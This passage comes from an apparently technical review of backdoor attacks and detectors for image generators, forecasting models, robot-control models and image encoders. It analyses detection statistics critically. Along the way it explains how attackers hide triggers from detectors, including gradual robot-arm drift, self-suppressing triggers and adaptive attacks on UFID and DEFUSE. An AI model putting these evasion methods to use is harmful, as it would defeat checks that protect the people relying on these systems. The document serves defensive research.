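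The attacker gives up the choice of output. A driver who looks at a phone 20° to the right would appear to be looking 20° to the left, which might set off the same alarm. A shift of −20° would make this driver appear to look straight ahead, but it would fail if the phone were somewhere else. As with the truck label in CLIP, an attacker who matches the clean distribution perfectly can't make any one answer more common. These backdoors are therefore better suited to causing errors than to producing a particular result.

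### An error in one small region

Li and colleagues tested a target that depends on the input. In their option-pricing attack, certain market conditions make the network's price about 1.5 times the correct one. The triggered prices vary as the correct prices do, but their average and spread are both about 1.5 times as large.

To meet the conditions, three of the five inputs must each fall within a particular tenth of their range, which alone rules out 999 of every 1,000 random inputs. The conditions on the other two inputs narrow the region further, so ordinary testing would almost never reach it.

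To keep the error from spreading, Li and colleagues surrounded the mispriced samples in the training data with correctly priced ones. This reduced the rise in mean squared error on ordinary inputs from 30% to 2.6%. The attack succeeded on 96.5% of triggered inputs with the correct samples and 97% without them, so the results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that this step is necessary for success. In a second experiment with a different region, adding the same number of correct samples raised the error on ordinary inputs to 21% above that of a clean network and cut the success rate from 95% to 85%. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

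Their defence relies on an oracle, a slow conventional method that calculates the correct price for any input. The defender starts from the training samples with the largest errors and moves each one step by step towards inputs where the network and the oracle disagree more. Large errors are normal far from any training data, but one surrounded by training data is suspicious, because a network should be accurate where it was trained on many examples.

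The search ended at 15,847 different points. Six of them were in or next to the backdoor region, and each had more than 1,100 training samples nearby, while no other point had more than 500. Removing the samples near those six points eliminated 1,823 of the 2,000 mispriced samples and only 24 of the 200,000 clean ones. Li and colleagues then retrained the network with the correct prices for the points they had found. The error in the backdoor region was about half what it was when they kept the suspicious samples, so one round did not fully repair the network.

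Li and colleagues recommend this search as requiring less computation than checking every label with the oracle, but that seems doubtful in their own example. The search started from 21,000 samples, and with five inputs, each step needs about six oracle calculations. Just two steps from every sample would take about 252,000 calculations, more than the 210,000 needed to check the entire training set.

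The defence works because the poisoned samples are close together in the input space, even though their outputs are not. A trigger such as white tape can appear on any face in any lighting, so its samples might not form a dense region. A gaze estimator also has no oracle to give the correct gaze direction for an arbitrary photograph.

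## Do image generators, forecasts and robot actions show the same pattern?

An image, a forecast and a robot's next movement are all lists of numbers, so the relation between attack error and spread holds for them too. If a backdoored image generator reproduces the attacker's picture with a mean squared error of 0.01, the mean squared difference between two random triggered images is at most about 0.02. The three kinds of model differ mainly in how much their clean outputs vary and which outputs a defender would think to compare.

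### One picture from any noise

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Different starting noise gives a different image. In the simplest attacks, the trigger is a pattern, such as a white square, on top of the starting noise. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model produces the same picture, such as a pink hat, whatever the rest of the noise looks like.

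An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, turned this agreement into a test for a whole model. The defender needs the model's weights but no images. The test begins with trigger inversion, which here relies on how diffusion works. Starting noise is zero on average, but with a trigger τ on top it averages τ. To get from there to the target picture, a backdoored model has to remove the trigger bit by bit, so its output at the first step contains a share of the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern τ with

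average of M(ε + τ) ≈ λτ

where M is the model's output at the first step, ε is random noise, and λ is the share, which An and colleagues set to 0.5.

Finding such a pattern proves nothing by itself. In a model whose noise predictions average zero, τ = 0 satisfies the condition whether or not there is a backdoor. Elijah therefore adds the pattern to several random noises, generates an image from each, and calculates a uniformity score:

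S = average of ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs of images

Despite the name, a low score means the images are alike. Elijah also measures how noisy the images are, because a wrong trigger often makes a clean model produce poor, grainy images, while the attacker's target is normally a proper image. The defender can learn the thresholds for both measures from clean models alone, or from clean models and models with some other backdoor.

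An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks. They detected backdoors with 98% to 100% accuracy for every combination of attack and model type. Their removal method cut the attacks' success rates by at least 96%. But further training on a tenth of the clean data, which they tried on only one backdoor, left it almost intact.

Later tests found Elijah less reliable. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) tested it on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. With the attacks' standard triggers, its accuracy was 75%, 58% and 28% for the same three attacks, while flagging every model would have given 67%. In the worst case, it found 12% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones. A failed search for the trigger would explain the misses but not so many false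 alarms, so the limits may not have suited these models. *BadRSSD* (2026), a paper on another attack, reports that Elijah detected about 100% of backdoors from BadDiffusion, one of the three attacks, but only 5% to 18% of BadRSSD's own. The BadDiffusion result is closer to the original than the 75% accuracy in Truong and Le's test.

In an example from Truong and Le, a backdoored model's outputs agreed only when the reconstructed trigger was good enough to activate the backdoor. With a small stop sign as the original trigger, Elijah's reconstruction produced the target picture 28% of the time, and the average difference between the images was 0.39. The reconstruction from their own method, PureDiffusion, produced the target 91% of the time, and the average difference was 0.0006.

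PureDiffusion searches over as many as 50 steps instead of one. Like DRMGuard, it guides the search by requiring the model to respond similarly to different noises. Its accuracy was 100% on the standard triggers and 83% to 99% on harder ones.

### Disturbing a single input

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for companies that offer someone else's image generator to the public and want to check each request as it arrives. The test needs only the requests and the resulting images. It makes several slightly altered copies of an input and generates an image from each. If the model starts from noise, the test adds a little more noise, and if the model starts from text, it adds an unrelated phrase such as "Iron Man". A trigger normally survives such changes, so a triggered input keeps producing the target, while a clean input should give varied images.

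UFID then computes an embedding of every image with a separate encoder and treats the images as points in a graph, in which each connecting line has the cosine similarity of its two images as its weight. For n images, the graph density is

density = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (n(n − 1))

Four images have six pairs, but the printed formula divides by n(n − 1), which is 12. It therefore gives half the average similarity, and its highest possible value is 0.5. The similarities in this example are made up.

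| Four images from one input | Similarities of the six pairs | Sum | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Triggered, one target picture | 0.98 six times | 5.88 | 0.49 |
| Triggered, two target pictures, two images of each | 0.98 twice, 0.5 four times | 3.96 | 0.33 |
| Triggered, four different pictures of horses | 0.7 six times | 4.20 | 0.35 |

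A backdoor with a single target picture stands out clearly. With two targets, or a whole category as the target, the density is much closer to the clean value, and a clean request that happens to produce similar images could reach the same density.

The measured AUCs follow the same order. Guan and colleagues tested each attack on two datasets.

| Attack | Input | What the trigger produces | AUC |
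|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Noise | One picture | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | Noise | One picture | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | Noise | Handwritten sevens | 1.00, 0.98 |
| TrojDiff | Noise | One category of the training images | 0.98, 0.96 |
| VillanDiffusion | Text | One picture of a cat | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Rickrolling | Text | Drawings of a bird with blue eyes | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Rickrolling | Text | Black and white photos | 0.87, 0.87 |
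| Personalization | Text | Pictures of a toy cat | 0.82, 0.81 |

Detection also depends on the encoder. On one of the datasets, UFID's AUC for the VillanDiffusion attack was 0.90 to 0.97 with four versions of CLIP, but only 0.64 and 0.68 with two encoders trained on ImageNet. The generated images were presumably just as alike in both tests, so an unsuitable encoder can hide a cluster that is obvious in the images themselves.

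The extra noise has only 1% of the original noise's weight, so it's less obvious why adding it should work. Some of the variety among clean images probably comes from the generator, because the standard sampling method adds fresh noise at every step. Other samplers add none, so a clean image might hardly change when the input does, and UFID could wrongly flag it as triggered.

Guan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about UFID and trains the model so that the trigger produces a mixture of the target and ordinary images. UFID's performance fell gradually as the share of ordinary images grew. They consider the attack a failure by that point, because the average squared error between the triggered images and the target had risen above 0.15. But the average would also be 0.15 if half of the images matched the target exactly and the others had an error of 0.3. An attacker who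 can try several times may be content to hit the target half the time.

### Several targets in one generator

*Parasite* (2025), which proposes a backdoor for diffusion models, attributes the success of defences partly to the relatively fixed targets of earlier attacks. BadT2I has the least fixed target of these attacks. When a request mentions a motorbike and contains the trigger, the model draws a bicycle instead, in whatever setting the request describes. The bicycles vary as much as motorbikes would, and UFID's scores for triggered and clean requests overlapped almost completely. Guan and colleagues still detected the attack by also checking whether the picture matched the request, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94 for three versions of BadT2I.

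An attacker can also give one model several triggers. In *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), different triggers turned the same object into different targets without obvious interference, and the rest of the scene mostly still matched the request.

Truong and Le measured how using several targets affects a test based on agreement between images. PureDiffusion flags a model if clean images, made without the reconstructed trigger, differ from one another at least five times as much as images made with it. Suppose triggered images are divided equally among three target pictures, and any two of these pictures differ as much as two clean images do. Two thirds of all pairs of triggered images then show different targets, so clean images differ from one another only 1.5 times as much as triggered ones. The ratio would reach five only if about nine tenths of the triggered images showed the same target.

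In the experiment with three targets, this test detected 52% of the backdoored models. If the calculation is roughly right, the reconstructed trigger almost always produced one target in about half of the models and a mixture of targets in the rest.

PureDiffusion's second test uses the reconstructed trigger instead of the images. In a clean model the search tends to end near τ = 0, so a trigger that differs a lot from harmless noise is suspicious. This test found 97% of the models with three targets. It found only 24% of the models in which the attacker had made the trigger resemble noise, but the test for agreement found 97% of the same models.

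Flagging a model when either test flags it should therefore work well, and Truong and Le report detection rates of 98% and 97% for the combination. But their figures for clean models can't all be right. With three targets, they report that the agreement test correctly cleared 93% of clean models and the combination cleared 99%. The combination flags every model that the agreement test flags, so it can't clear more models than that test alone. Perhaps the figures come from separate runs.

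### The same bend in every forecast

A forecasting model takes the recent history of some quantities, such as traffic at many sensors, and predicts their next values. The attacker's target is a shape, such as a hump, that appears in the forecast for certain sensors whenever the history contains the trigger.

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who controls only the training data. In forecasting, the label for each stretch of a series is the next stretch, so the attacker has to write both the trigger and the target shape into the series. Anyone with the data can then find copies of the shape, much like the identical labels in the head-pose experiments.

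The copies don't begin at the same level. The attack adds the shape to the last reading before the trigger, which hides the agreement from a simple comparison. Suppose the shape is +10, +20, +10. A sensor that last counted 100 cars gets the values 110, 120, 110, and one that last counted 400 gets 410, 420, 410. These values are 300 apart, but they become identical once we subtract the last reading. Clean forecasts would still differ after this step, at least if they were for different times of day. (Forecasts for 8 a.m. on several weekdays might all show the same hump because of the rush hour.)

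Lin and colleagues think people are poor judges of whether a series looks odd, so they use anomaly detectors to measure how well the attack is hidden, reasoning that a conspicuous trigger would differ from the original data. They also limit the size of both the trigger and the target shape, so a better hidden attack can bend the forecast less. But an anomaly detector flags unusual values, and a modest hump that occurs hundreds of times is not unusual. If the detector is trained on the poisoned series, the repetition may even make the hump look more normal. Searching the series for exact repeats, after removing the level, would be a more direct test.

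*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from forecasts of 12 steps to 720. Compared with BackTime, the average error between the triggered forecasts and the target was 57% lower, and the error on clean inputs changed by less than 1%. Of the defences tested, only further training on half of the training data removed the backdoor almost entirely.

The attacker in BadTime runs the training service that receives the victim's data. The victim never has to see the altered copy, so it can't screen the data used for training. Xiang and colleagues keep the trigger inconspicuous by penalising sudden jumps and values outside the historical range, and both penalties apply to the model's input.

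BackTime's measure of stealth applies to the data, and BadTime's rules apply to the trigger. Neither involves comparing triggered forecasts with one another or searching for the repeated shape.

A defender who measured the spread of whole forecasts could easily overlook BadTime's backdoor. In the default setting, the target is a hump that takes up 52 of 96 steps in a tenth of the variables, and training keeps the other forecasts accurate. If every variable and step contributes equally to the variance, reproducing the hump perfectly removes only about 5% of the total. A defender who examined each variable separately would find some whose forecasts hardly varied for half of their length.

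According to Xiang and colleagues, another attack, TDBA, separates the time of the trigger from the time of the target shape. The trigger determines where in the forecast the shape appears, which works like having many targets. For example, a hump of 10, 20, 10 fits into a 12-step forecast at ten positions. If all ten are equally common and the forecast is otherwise flat, the average cosine similarity between two forecasts is only about 0.25 when compared step by step. It rises to 1 if we first shift one forecast so the humps line up. With 12 steps there are few shifts to try, so TDBA hides the repetition only from a defender who doesn't try them.

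### Why a constant movement stands out

Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and returns the next movements. To reach for a cup, the robot must move differently depending on where the cup is. A backdoor that always returns one fixed movement does so wherever the cup is, so its outputs match across scenes in which clean outputs would differ.

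A fixed movement can also look wrong in a single recording, even without others for comparison. Joints normally speed up and slow down gradually, so a sudden jump is visible if a joint's speed goes from 2 to 3 to 4 units and then to a constant 10.

Some attacks from 2026 are designed to avoid this second sign. SilentDrift makes the arm drift gradually off course by changing its path, and FlowHijack is also designed to produce harmful motion that looks physically normal. Small changes can add up because these models often plan many movements at once. For example, if single movements vary by 1 mm and the backdoor adds 0.1 mm to each, no single movement looks unusual, but after 50 of them the arm is 5 mm off.

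However, smooth motion doesn't remove the agreement between recordings. If the drift always went in the same direction, a defender could find it by averaging over triggered movements, as with the constant shift in the gaze readings. The defender would need many movements, because successive movements of an arm are far from independent.

### What the detectors found on robot arms

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) compares several attacks on a model for a small robot arm, using recorded scenes from two tasks. Three of the paper's detectors are relevant here.

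- An isolation forest splits the data at random values again and again. Unusual points end up alone after only a few splits. Syeda and Elmahallawy fitted it to 100 clean movements, with a limit that flags about 10% of clean movements by design.
- STRIP again blends the input with other images, and here it reports a backdoor if triggered outputs vary less than half as much as clean ones.
- A distribution test compares triggered with clean movements for each joint, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is 0 for identical distributions, and the limit is 1.

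These tests respond to different things. The isolation forest mainly detects displacement, because a movement in the middle of the clean range looks ordinary however often it recurs. STRIP looks for outputs that stay the same, much as UFID does. The distribution test can detect both. If clean and triggered movements follow bell curves with the same average, but the triggered ones have a tenth of the spread, the divergence from the clean distribution is

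ln(10) + 0.01/2 − 1/2 ≈ 1.8

which is above the limit even though nothing has been displaced.

Each cell below gives the result for sorting cubes, then for picking up and placing a toy brick. The last two attacks are by Syeda and Elmahallawy. Adding one word to the instruction activates them, and adding another suppresses them even when the rest of the trigger is present.

| Attack | Success rate | Flagged by isolation forest | Variation relative to clean (STRIP) | Divergence |
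|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 86%, 74% | 98%, 96% | 0.93, 16.45 | 110, 61 |
| BadVLA | 38%, 82% | 98%, 99% | 1.24, 0.11 | 123, 104 |
| TabVLA | 38%, 73% | 13%, 8% | 0.97, 1.04 | 1.8, 1.6 |
| SilentDrift | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% | not reported | 54, 32 |
| Self-Suppressing | 67%, 66% | 1%, 9% | 3.53, 4.96 | 144, 109 |
| Multi-Trigger | 71%, 63% | 3%, 18% | 1.36, 4.96 | 144, 100 |

State Backdoor and BadVLA are easy to detect because their movements are far from the clean ones, by 14 to 19 standard deviations on average. The evidence that these movements agree with one another is much weaker. Only BadVLA on the second task had clearly less variation than clean outputs, and State Backdoor had 16 times as much there. These results don't look like the tight clusters of the gaze models and encoders, although STRIP varies the picture within one scene and so doesn't directly test whether movements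 agree across scenes.

TabVLA and SilentDrift both failed to implant reliably in this experiment, in which they used a tenth as much poisoned data as the other attacks. Their low detection rates therefore don't show that they are well hidden. TabVLA's 73% overstates its success, because 44% of clean inputs also produced its target on that task. SilentDrift never reached its target but still had a high divergence, so a high value doesn't prove that a backdoor works.

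### Was the backdoor active?

The two newer attacks did implant their backdoors. The isolation forest flagged only 1% to 18% of their movements, about the same share as for clean movements. But their divergences on the distribution test were 100 to 144, as high as those of the attacks that the isolation forest caught almost every time.

One explanation is that the two tests used different instructions. The description of the isolation forest doesn't specify whether the instruction contained the activating word or the suppressing one, but several details suggest the suppressing one. The average distance between triggered and clean movements was 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations for the newer attacks and 14 to 19 for State Backdoor, although the divergences were similar. In another test, on a larger model, Syeda and Elmahallawy treat a near-zero distance as confirmation that suppressed behaviour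 matches clean behaviour, which makes sense only if they measured the distance with the attack suppressed.

A third attack in the same paper, which has no suppressing word, fits this reading. On the sorting task, it succeeded 79% of the time with its full trigger but 0% of the time in a test that replayed the triggered input. That test must have used an incomplete trigger, and the isolation forest, which flagged 11%, was probably run with an incomplete trigger too. When Syeda and Elmahallawy changed the trigger so that a part previously too weak to matter had an effect, the isolation forest flagged 100% and the distance rose from 1 to 15.

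The low figures therefore probably show that a backdoor looks clean while it is suppressed, which helps an attacker who can choose when to activate it. They are weak evidence that the isolation forest misses the harmful movements themselves.

On the larger model, OpenVLA, the distribution test gave divergences of only 0.04 to 0.12, well below the limit, while the two newer attacks succeeded 24% to 50% of the time. (The paper's limitations section contradicts this, stating that the test detected the attacks on most of these tasks.) Syeda and Elmahallawy attribute the low values to a smaller change in the movements. The choice of target may also have helped, because the target is mostly the reverse of the correct movement, like the gaze readings with left and right exchanged, rather than one fixed movement. Reversing the movements preserves their distribution only if it is symmetric around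 zero. That is plausible for OpenVLA's outputs, which are small steps relative to the arm's current position, but less so for the smaller arm's outputs, which are joint positions.

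## What can a defender still see when the outputs look clean?

Triggered outputs can "look clean" in two ways. Their distribution might match that of the outputs for all clean inputs, or only that of the outputs for clean inputs of the target class. If the target is a truck, matching all clean inputs would spread the triggered embeddings over trucks, cats, ships and everything else in the usual proportions. Matching the target class would spread them only as widely as the embeddings of real trucks. A working attack can match the target class, but it can't match all clean inputs, as DRUPE's results on CLIP showed.

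### A lower limit on the difference

Let R be the target region, the set of outputs that achieve the attacker's goal. For a classifier built on an encoder, R contains every embedding that the classifier labels as a truck. For a gaze estimator, it might contain every reading within 2° of the target. Let a be the probability that a triggered output falls in R, and p the probability that a clean output does.

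The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Since R is one of the sets, the distance between the triggered and clean distributions is at least the difference on R:

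TV ≥ a − p

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) reports measured success rates of 96% to 97% for DRUPE on three tasks, so it is realistic to assume that 97% of triggered outputs fall in the target region R (a = 0.97). If 5% of clean outputs also fall in R, the total variation distance (TV) between triggered and clean outputs is at least 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. Suppose a defender sees one output that is equally likely to be triggered or clean, and guesses "triggered" whenever it is in R. The defender will be right for 97% of triggered outputs and 95% of clean ones, or 96% overall. The best possible rule is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is also 96% if TV is exactly 0.92.

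The limit is much weaker for a common target. If drivers look straight ahead 70% of the time, and a backdoor makes the reading "straight ahead" 97% of the time, the backdoored readings have to differ from clean ones by only 0.27.

The limit nearly disappears when triggered outputs are compared with the target class alone. If a classifier recognises 95% of real trucks, for example, a − p is only 0.02. However, triggered outputs that perfectly match one class are usually still more concentrated than clean outputs as a whole. The total variance of clean outputs is the average variance within classes plus the variance between class averages, and outputs that imitate a single class lack the variance between classes. This may be one reason DRUPE's triggered embeddings were still slightly more alike than clean ones.

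### When only a few inputs have the trigger

A defender who watches a model in use sees mostly clean outputs. If 1% of the inputs have the trigger, the share of outputs in the target region is

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0592

which is 0.92 percentage points above the usual 5%. For n outputs, the standard error of the share is √(0.05 × 0.95/n). Setting three standard errors equal to 0.0092 gives an n of about 5,000. Among 5,000 outputs, the defender would expect 250 in the region without an attack and 296 with one. (Chance also affects the attacked sample, so the measured rise would fall short of three standard errors about half the time.)

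The number of outputs the defender needs grows with the inverse square of the triggered share. With 0.1% triggered, the defender needs about 500,000. A rarer target reduces this number. With p = 0.01 and 1% triggered, about 1,000 outputs are enough.

This calculation assumes that the defender knows both R and p. If they have to estimate p from a separate clean sample of the same size, each sample needs about 10,000 outputs. p may also change after they estimate it. For example, the share of trucks a traffic camera records may rise from 5% one week to 6% the next, which is a larger change than the backdoor causes.

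A defender who doesn't know the target could check every label. With 43 kinds of traffic signs and a threshold of three standard errors, chance alone would raise at least one false alarm about 6% of the time. But someone who uses an encoder only to store embeddings may have no labels to check, and the target region could be anywhere.

### Why a small sliced distance is possible anyway

DRUPE's training reduces the sliced Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean embeddings. This is consistent with the limit above, which requires the two distributions to be far apart in total variation. Total variation depends on how much probability is in different places, while Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart those places are. If clean gaze readings were always even tenths of a degree and triggered ones always odd tenths, the total variation would be 1, but each reading would have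 to move only 0.1° to match.

Slicing can make a difference look smaller still. Suppose clean embeddings have 512 components and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the target region starts 1.64 standard deviations out along one direction. The region then contains 5% of clean embeddings. Shifting the whole cloud by 3.5 along that direction puts 97% of it in the region. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is 3.5, but most random lines are nearly at right angles to the shift and hardly register it. Averaged over all lines, the sliced distance is

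3.5 / √512 ≈ 0.15

A backdoor that works 97% of the time can therefore have a sliced distance of less than a sixth of a standard deviation. A defender who knew which line to project the outputs onto would see a distance of 3.5 standard deviations. Only a distance of exactly zero in every direction would contradict the limit.

### Does the embedding fit the image?

Triggered outputs can have exactly the same distribution as clean ones and still be wrong for their inputs. The gaze readings with left and right reversed had exactly the clean distribution, but each was wrong for the face in the photograph. Similarly, a triggered photograph of a cat may have an embedding that would be ordinary for an aeroplane. A defender who has both the photograph and the embedding can look for this mismatch.

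DeDe does this by training a decoder, a network that tries to redraw an image from its embedding. Given the embedding of the triggered cat, the decoder should draw something like an aeroplane. An embedding doesn't contain enough detail for an exact copy, so the decoder also sees a few small patches of the original. During training, DeDe hides 90% of the image. During testing it hides 99%, so that the decoder has to rely mostly on the embedding. The suspicion score is the squared difference between the pixels of the image x and its reconstruction x̂:

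score = ‖x − x̂‖²

The defender needs unlabelled images to train the decoder but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. The images can come from a different dataset, or from the encoder's own training data if less than 1% of it is poisoned. Training on 50,000 images took a little over an hour on one graphics card.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on 10,000 images, half of them triggered. Against DRUPE, it flagged 97.6% of the triggered images and 2.4% of the clean ones, with an AUC of 0.997. Its AUC against BadEncoder was slightly lower, at 0.981, so spreading the embeddings apart gave DRUPE no advantage, as we would expect because DeDe tests one image at a time. With a decoder trained on a different dataset, its AUC against DRUPE was 0.976.

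The AUCs are more informative than the detection rates here. In nearly all the tests with half the images triggered, the two rates add up to almost exactly 100%, so DeDe flagged about half of all images. A defender wouldn't know in advance what share of images to flag. The paper describes a threshold of 1.5 times the average training error, but it's hard to see why that rule would flag half so consistently.

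When only 1% of the images were triggered, DeDe flagged 98.5% of DRUPE's triggered images and 3.1% of the clean ones, or about three false alarms for each correct detection.

In the published examples, the reconstructions of DRUPE's triggered images also contained the trigger pattern. Because 99% of the image was hidden, most of that information must have come from the embedding. The triggered embeddings therefore seem to have shared something a decoder could detect, even though their average similarity was almost normal.

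### Comparing meaning instead of pixels

Two photographs of the same dog in different positions can differ in almost every pixel. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, therefore compare what the original and the reconstruction show. They adapt an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, so that it draws an image from the suspect encoder's embedding. A second encoder, DINOv2, then embeds both images. If G is the generator, f the suspect encoder and φ the second encoder, the score is

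s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(G(f(x))))

and a low value is suspicious. The generator has learned what natural images look like, so it tends to produce a recognisable object even when the embedding leaves out most of the detail.

DEFUSE found 80.2% of DRUPE's triggered images and 93.4% of BadEncoder's. In the DRUPE test, 84.7% of the images it flagged were triggered. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5 on the main measure in these tests, which suggests that half of the images were triggered. If so, DEFUSE flagged about 14% of the clean images in the DRUPE test. At the same rates, if only 1% of images were triggered, DEFUSE would raise about 18 false alarms for each correct detection.

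Chen and colleagues tested other attacks, but not DRUPE, with 1% of the data poisoned. When DEFUSE could remove at most 10% of the data, it found only 39% of BadEncoder's poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time afterwards. When they used the results and 10,000 clean images to train another classifier, it found 99.9% of the poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.1%.

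Chen and colleagues also ran DeDe on DRUPE, and it detected only 38.1% of the triggered images. They attribute this to their larger images, which are harder to reconstruct. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues reported a perfect AUC for one attack on CLIP with images of the same size. Chen and colleagues' second explanation is that the visible patches give the decoder so much information that it makes little use of the embedding. In a test on small traffic-sign images, they shrank the trigger until the reconstructions closely resembled the originals. DeDe's AUC fell to 0.824, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

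In the same comparison, the local density method that Huang, Erfani and colleagues developed for CLIP did almost as well on DRUPE as DEFUSE did. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the highest-ranked images match the triggered ones, was 0.79, compared with 0.81 for DEFUSE. On BadEncoder it reached only 0.61. The method uses only the arrangement of the embeddings, so in this reproduction DRUPE's outputs still had a visibly different arrangement from clean ones, even though DRUPE was designed to remove such differences.

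An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add a second, faint change to the triggered image to make the reconstruction match it better. In a test on 50 images where the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, this reduced the detector's AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before checking them raised the AUC to 0.90.

DEFUSE also needs a second encoder that the defender trusts. A defender who has one might prefer to use it in place of the suspect encoder, unless they need something specific to the suspect encoder, such as CLIP's link between images and captions. The method should also be less effective against a backdoor that changes the meaning only slightly, such as from one breed of dog to another, since the reconstruction would still show a dog.

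Reconstruction suits encoders because an embedding contains much of the information in the image. A gaze estimator outputs only two angles, which isn't enough information to reconstruct a face, so the defender would need another way to check its output, such as comparing it with that of a second estimator from an independent source. The second estimator would serve the same purpose as the slow pricing method in the option-pricing defence.

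### Covering the image bit by bit

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only the suspect encoder and the image to be checked, without a decoder or extra data. It divides the image into 256 cells and covers them one by one in random order, leaving each covered. It records the embedding after each step and stops when three quarters of the image is hidden.

The embedding of a clean image drifts steadily as more of the image is covered. If the image contains a working trigger, the embedding should hardly move at first, because the rest of the image has little effect on it. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps to a position that matches what is still visible.

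BackdoorIDS looks for this jump with DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that joins overlapping neighbourhoods. It sets the neighbourhood radius to a multiple of the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings, and flags the image if the sequence doesn't form a single cluster. Some made-up numbers, with a multiple of 5, show how this works:

| | Average distance among the first five | Radius | Largest gap later on | Clusters |
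|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Triggered image | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 2 |

The clean embeddings may end up far from where they started, but no single step is large, so they form one chain. The triggered image's first embeddings are almost identical, which makes its radius tiny, so the later jump splits the sequence.

BackdoorIDS tests for concentration within one image. DRUPE spreads out the embeddings of different triggered images, but that doesn't necessarily make any one image's embedding more sensitive to its background. BackdoorIDS flagged 82.8% of DRUPE's triggered images, compared with 95.8% of BadEncoder's. The two attacks used different encoders and tasks, so the spreading may explain little of the gap.

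Huang and colleagues found that the attack often failed on the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed. It reached its target on 49.0% of those images, compared with 89.5% of the images that BackdoorIDS caught. Overall, 7.6% of triggered images both escaped detection and reached the target.

False alarms are the larger problem. The paper reports a rate of 19.2% for DRUPE, but its counts of 2,138 false alarms among 11,998 clean images give 17.8%. When 5% of images contain the trigger, as in the test, there are about four false alarms per correct detection. If every flagged image counts as an error, accuracy on clean images falls from 75% to 56%. The defender also needs some idea of how the encoder behaves to choose the multiple that sets the radius. Huang and colleagues used 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP.

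BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds per image for DRUPE. Its inventors ran DeDe too, which gives three independent sets of results for that detector:

| Detector | Tested by | DRUPE's triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe | Hou and colleagues | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| DeDe | Chen and colleagues | 38.1% | about 13% |
| DeDe | Huang and colleagues | 69.9% | 20.9% |
| DEFUSE | Chen and colleagues | 80.2% | about 14% |
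| BackdoorIDS | Huang and colleagues | 82.8% | 17.8% |

(The approximate figures follow from the published precision, assuming that half of the images were triggered.)

Each detector did best in the tests of its own inventors. DeDe's results vary widely between papers, so the figures for DEFUSE and BackdoorIDS, which come from one team each, could easily change in an independent test. Still, in all five rows the detector flagged triggered images much more often than clean ones, whereas Beatrix barely distinguished DRUPE's images from clean ones.

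### Removing what belongs to the target class

DeDe, DEFUSE and BackdoorIDS can only raise an alarm once someone has used the trigger. A defender who wants to test a model beforehand could use MMBD, a detector for classifiers. For each label, it searches for an input that maximizes the margin between that label's score and the highest score of any other label. A label with an unusually large margin is probably an attacker's target.

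An ordinary label can also have a large margin if its class is very distinctive. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) reduces this problem by discouraging the search from using the class's own features. The search should then have little left to use for a clean label, but for the attacker's target label it can still use the trigger's features.

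To illustrate the effect, suppose a simplified classifier scores each class as w · y, where w is the class's weight vector and y is an input vector of length 1. The highest possible score for a class is the length of its w. Class A is distinctive and has w = (5, 0, 0), with all its weight on its own features. Class B is the attacker's target and has w = (0, 4, 2), where the 4 comes from the class's real features and the 2 from the trigger.

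| | Highest score | Highest score without the class's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, clean | 5 | 0 |
| Class B, backdoored | 4.5 | 2 |

The clean class looks more suspicious without the restriction, but with it, only the backdoored class scores above zero. Real networks are messier than this, so Yang and colleagues use about ten clean images to learn which features matter for each class, and add a penalty when the search produces similar features.

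They tested this on traffic-sign classifiers built on encoders they had attacked with DRUPE. MMBD detected the backdoor and identified the right label in 4% of runs on its own and in 60% with the penalty.

The sample is very small. Yang and colleagues describe five backdoored classifiers "with 2 different reference inputs for each model", which could mean five models or ten. They ran the detector five times on each, but runs on the same model aren't independent. If the 60% means six of ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%. If it means three of five, the interval is about 15% to 95%. The improvement over 4% is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The improved detector also wrongly flagged clean models in 14% of runs on other traffic-sign classifiers, so some of the 60% may be flags it would have raised even without a backdoor.

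The result suggests that DRUPE's triggered images don't have quite the same features as the target class. If they did, we would expect the penalty to suppress the trigger too. The same method raised detection of Tan and Shokri's attack from 0% to 40%.

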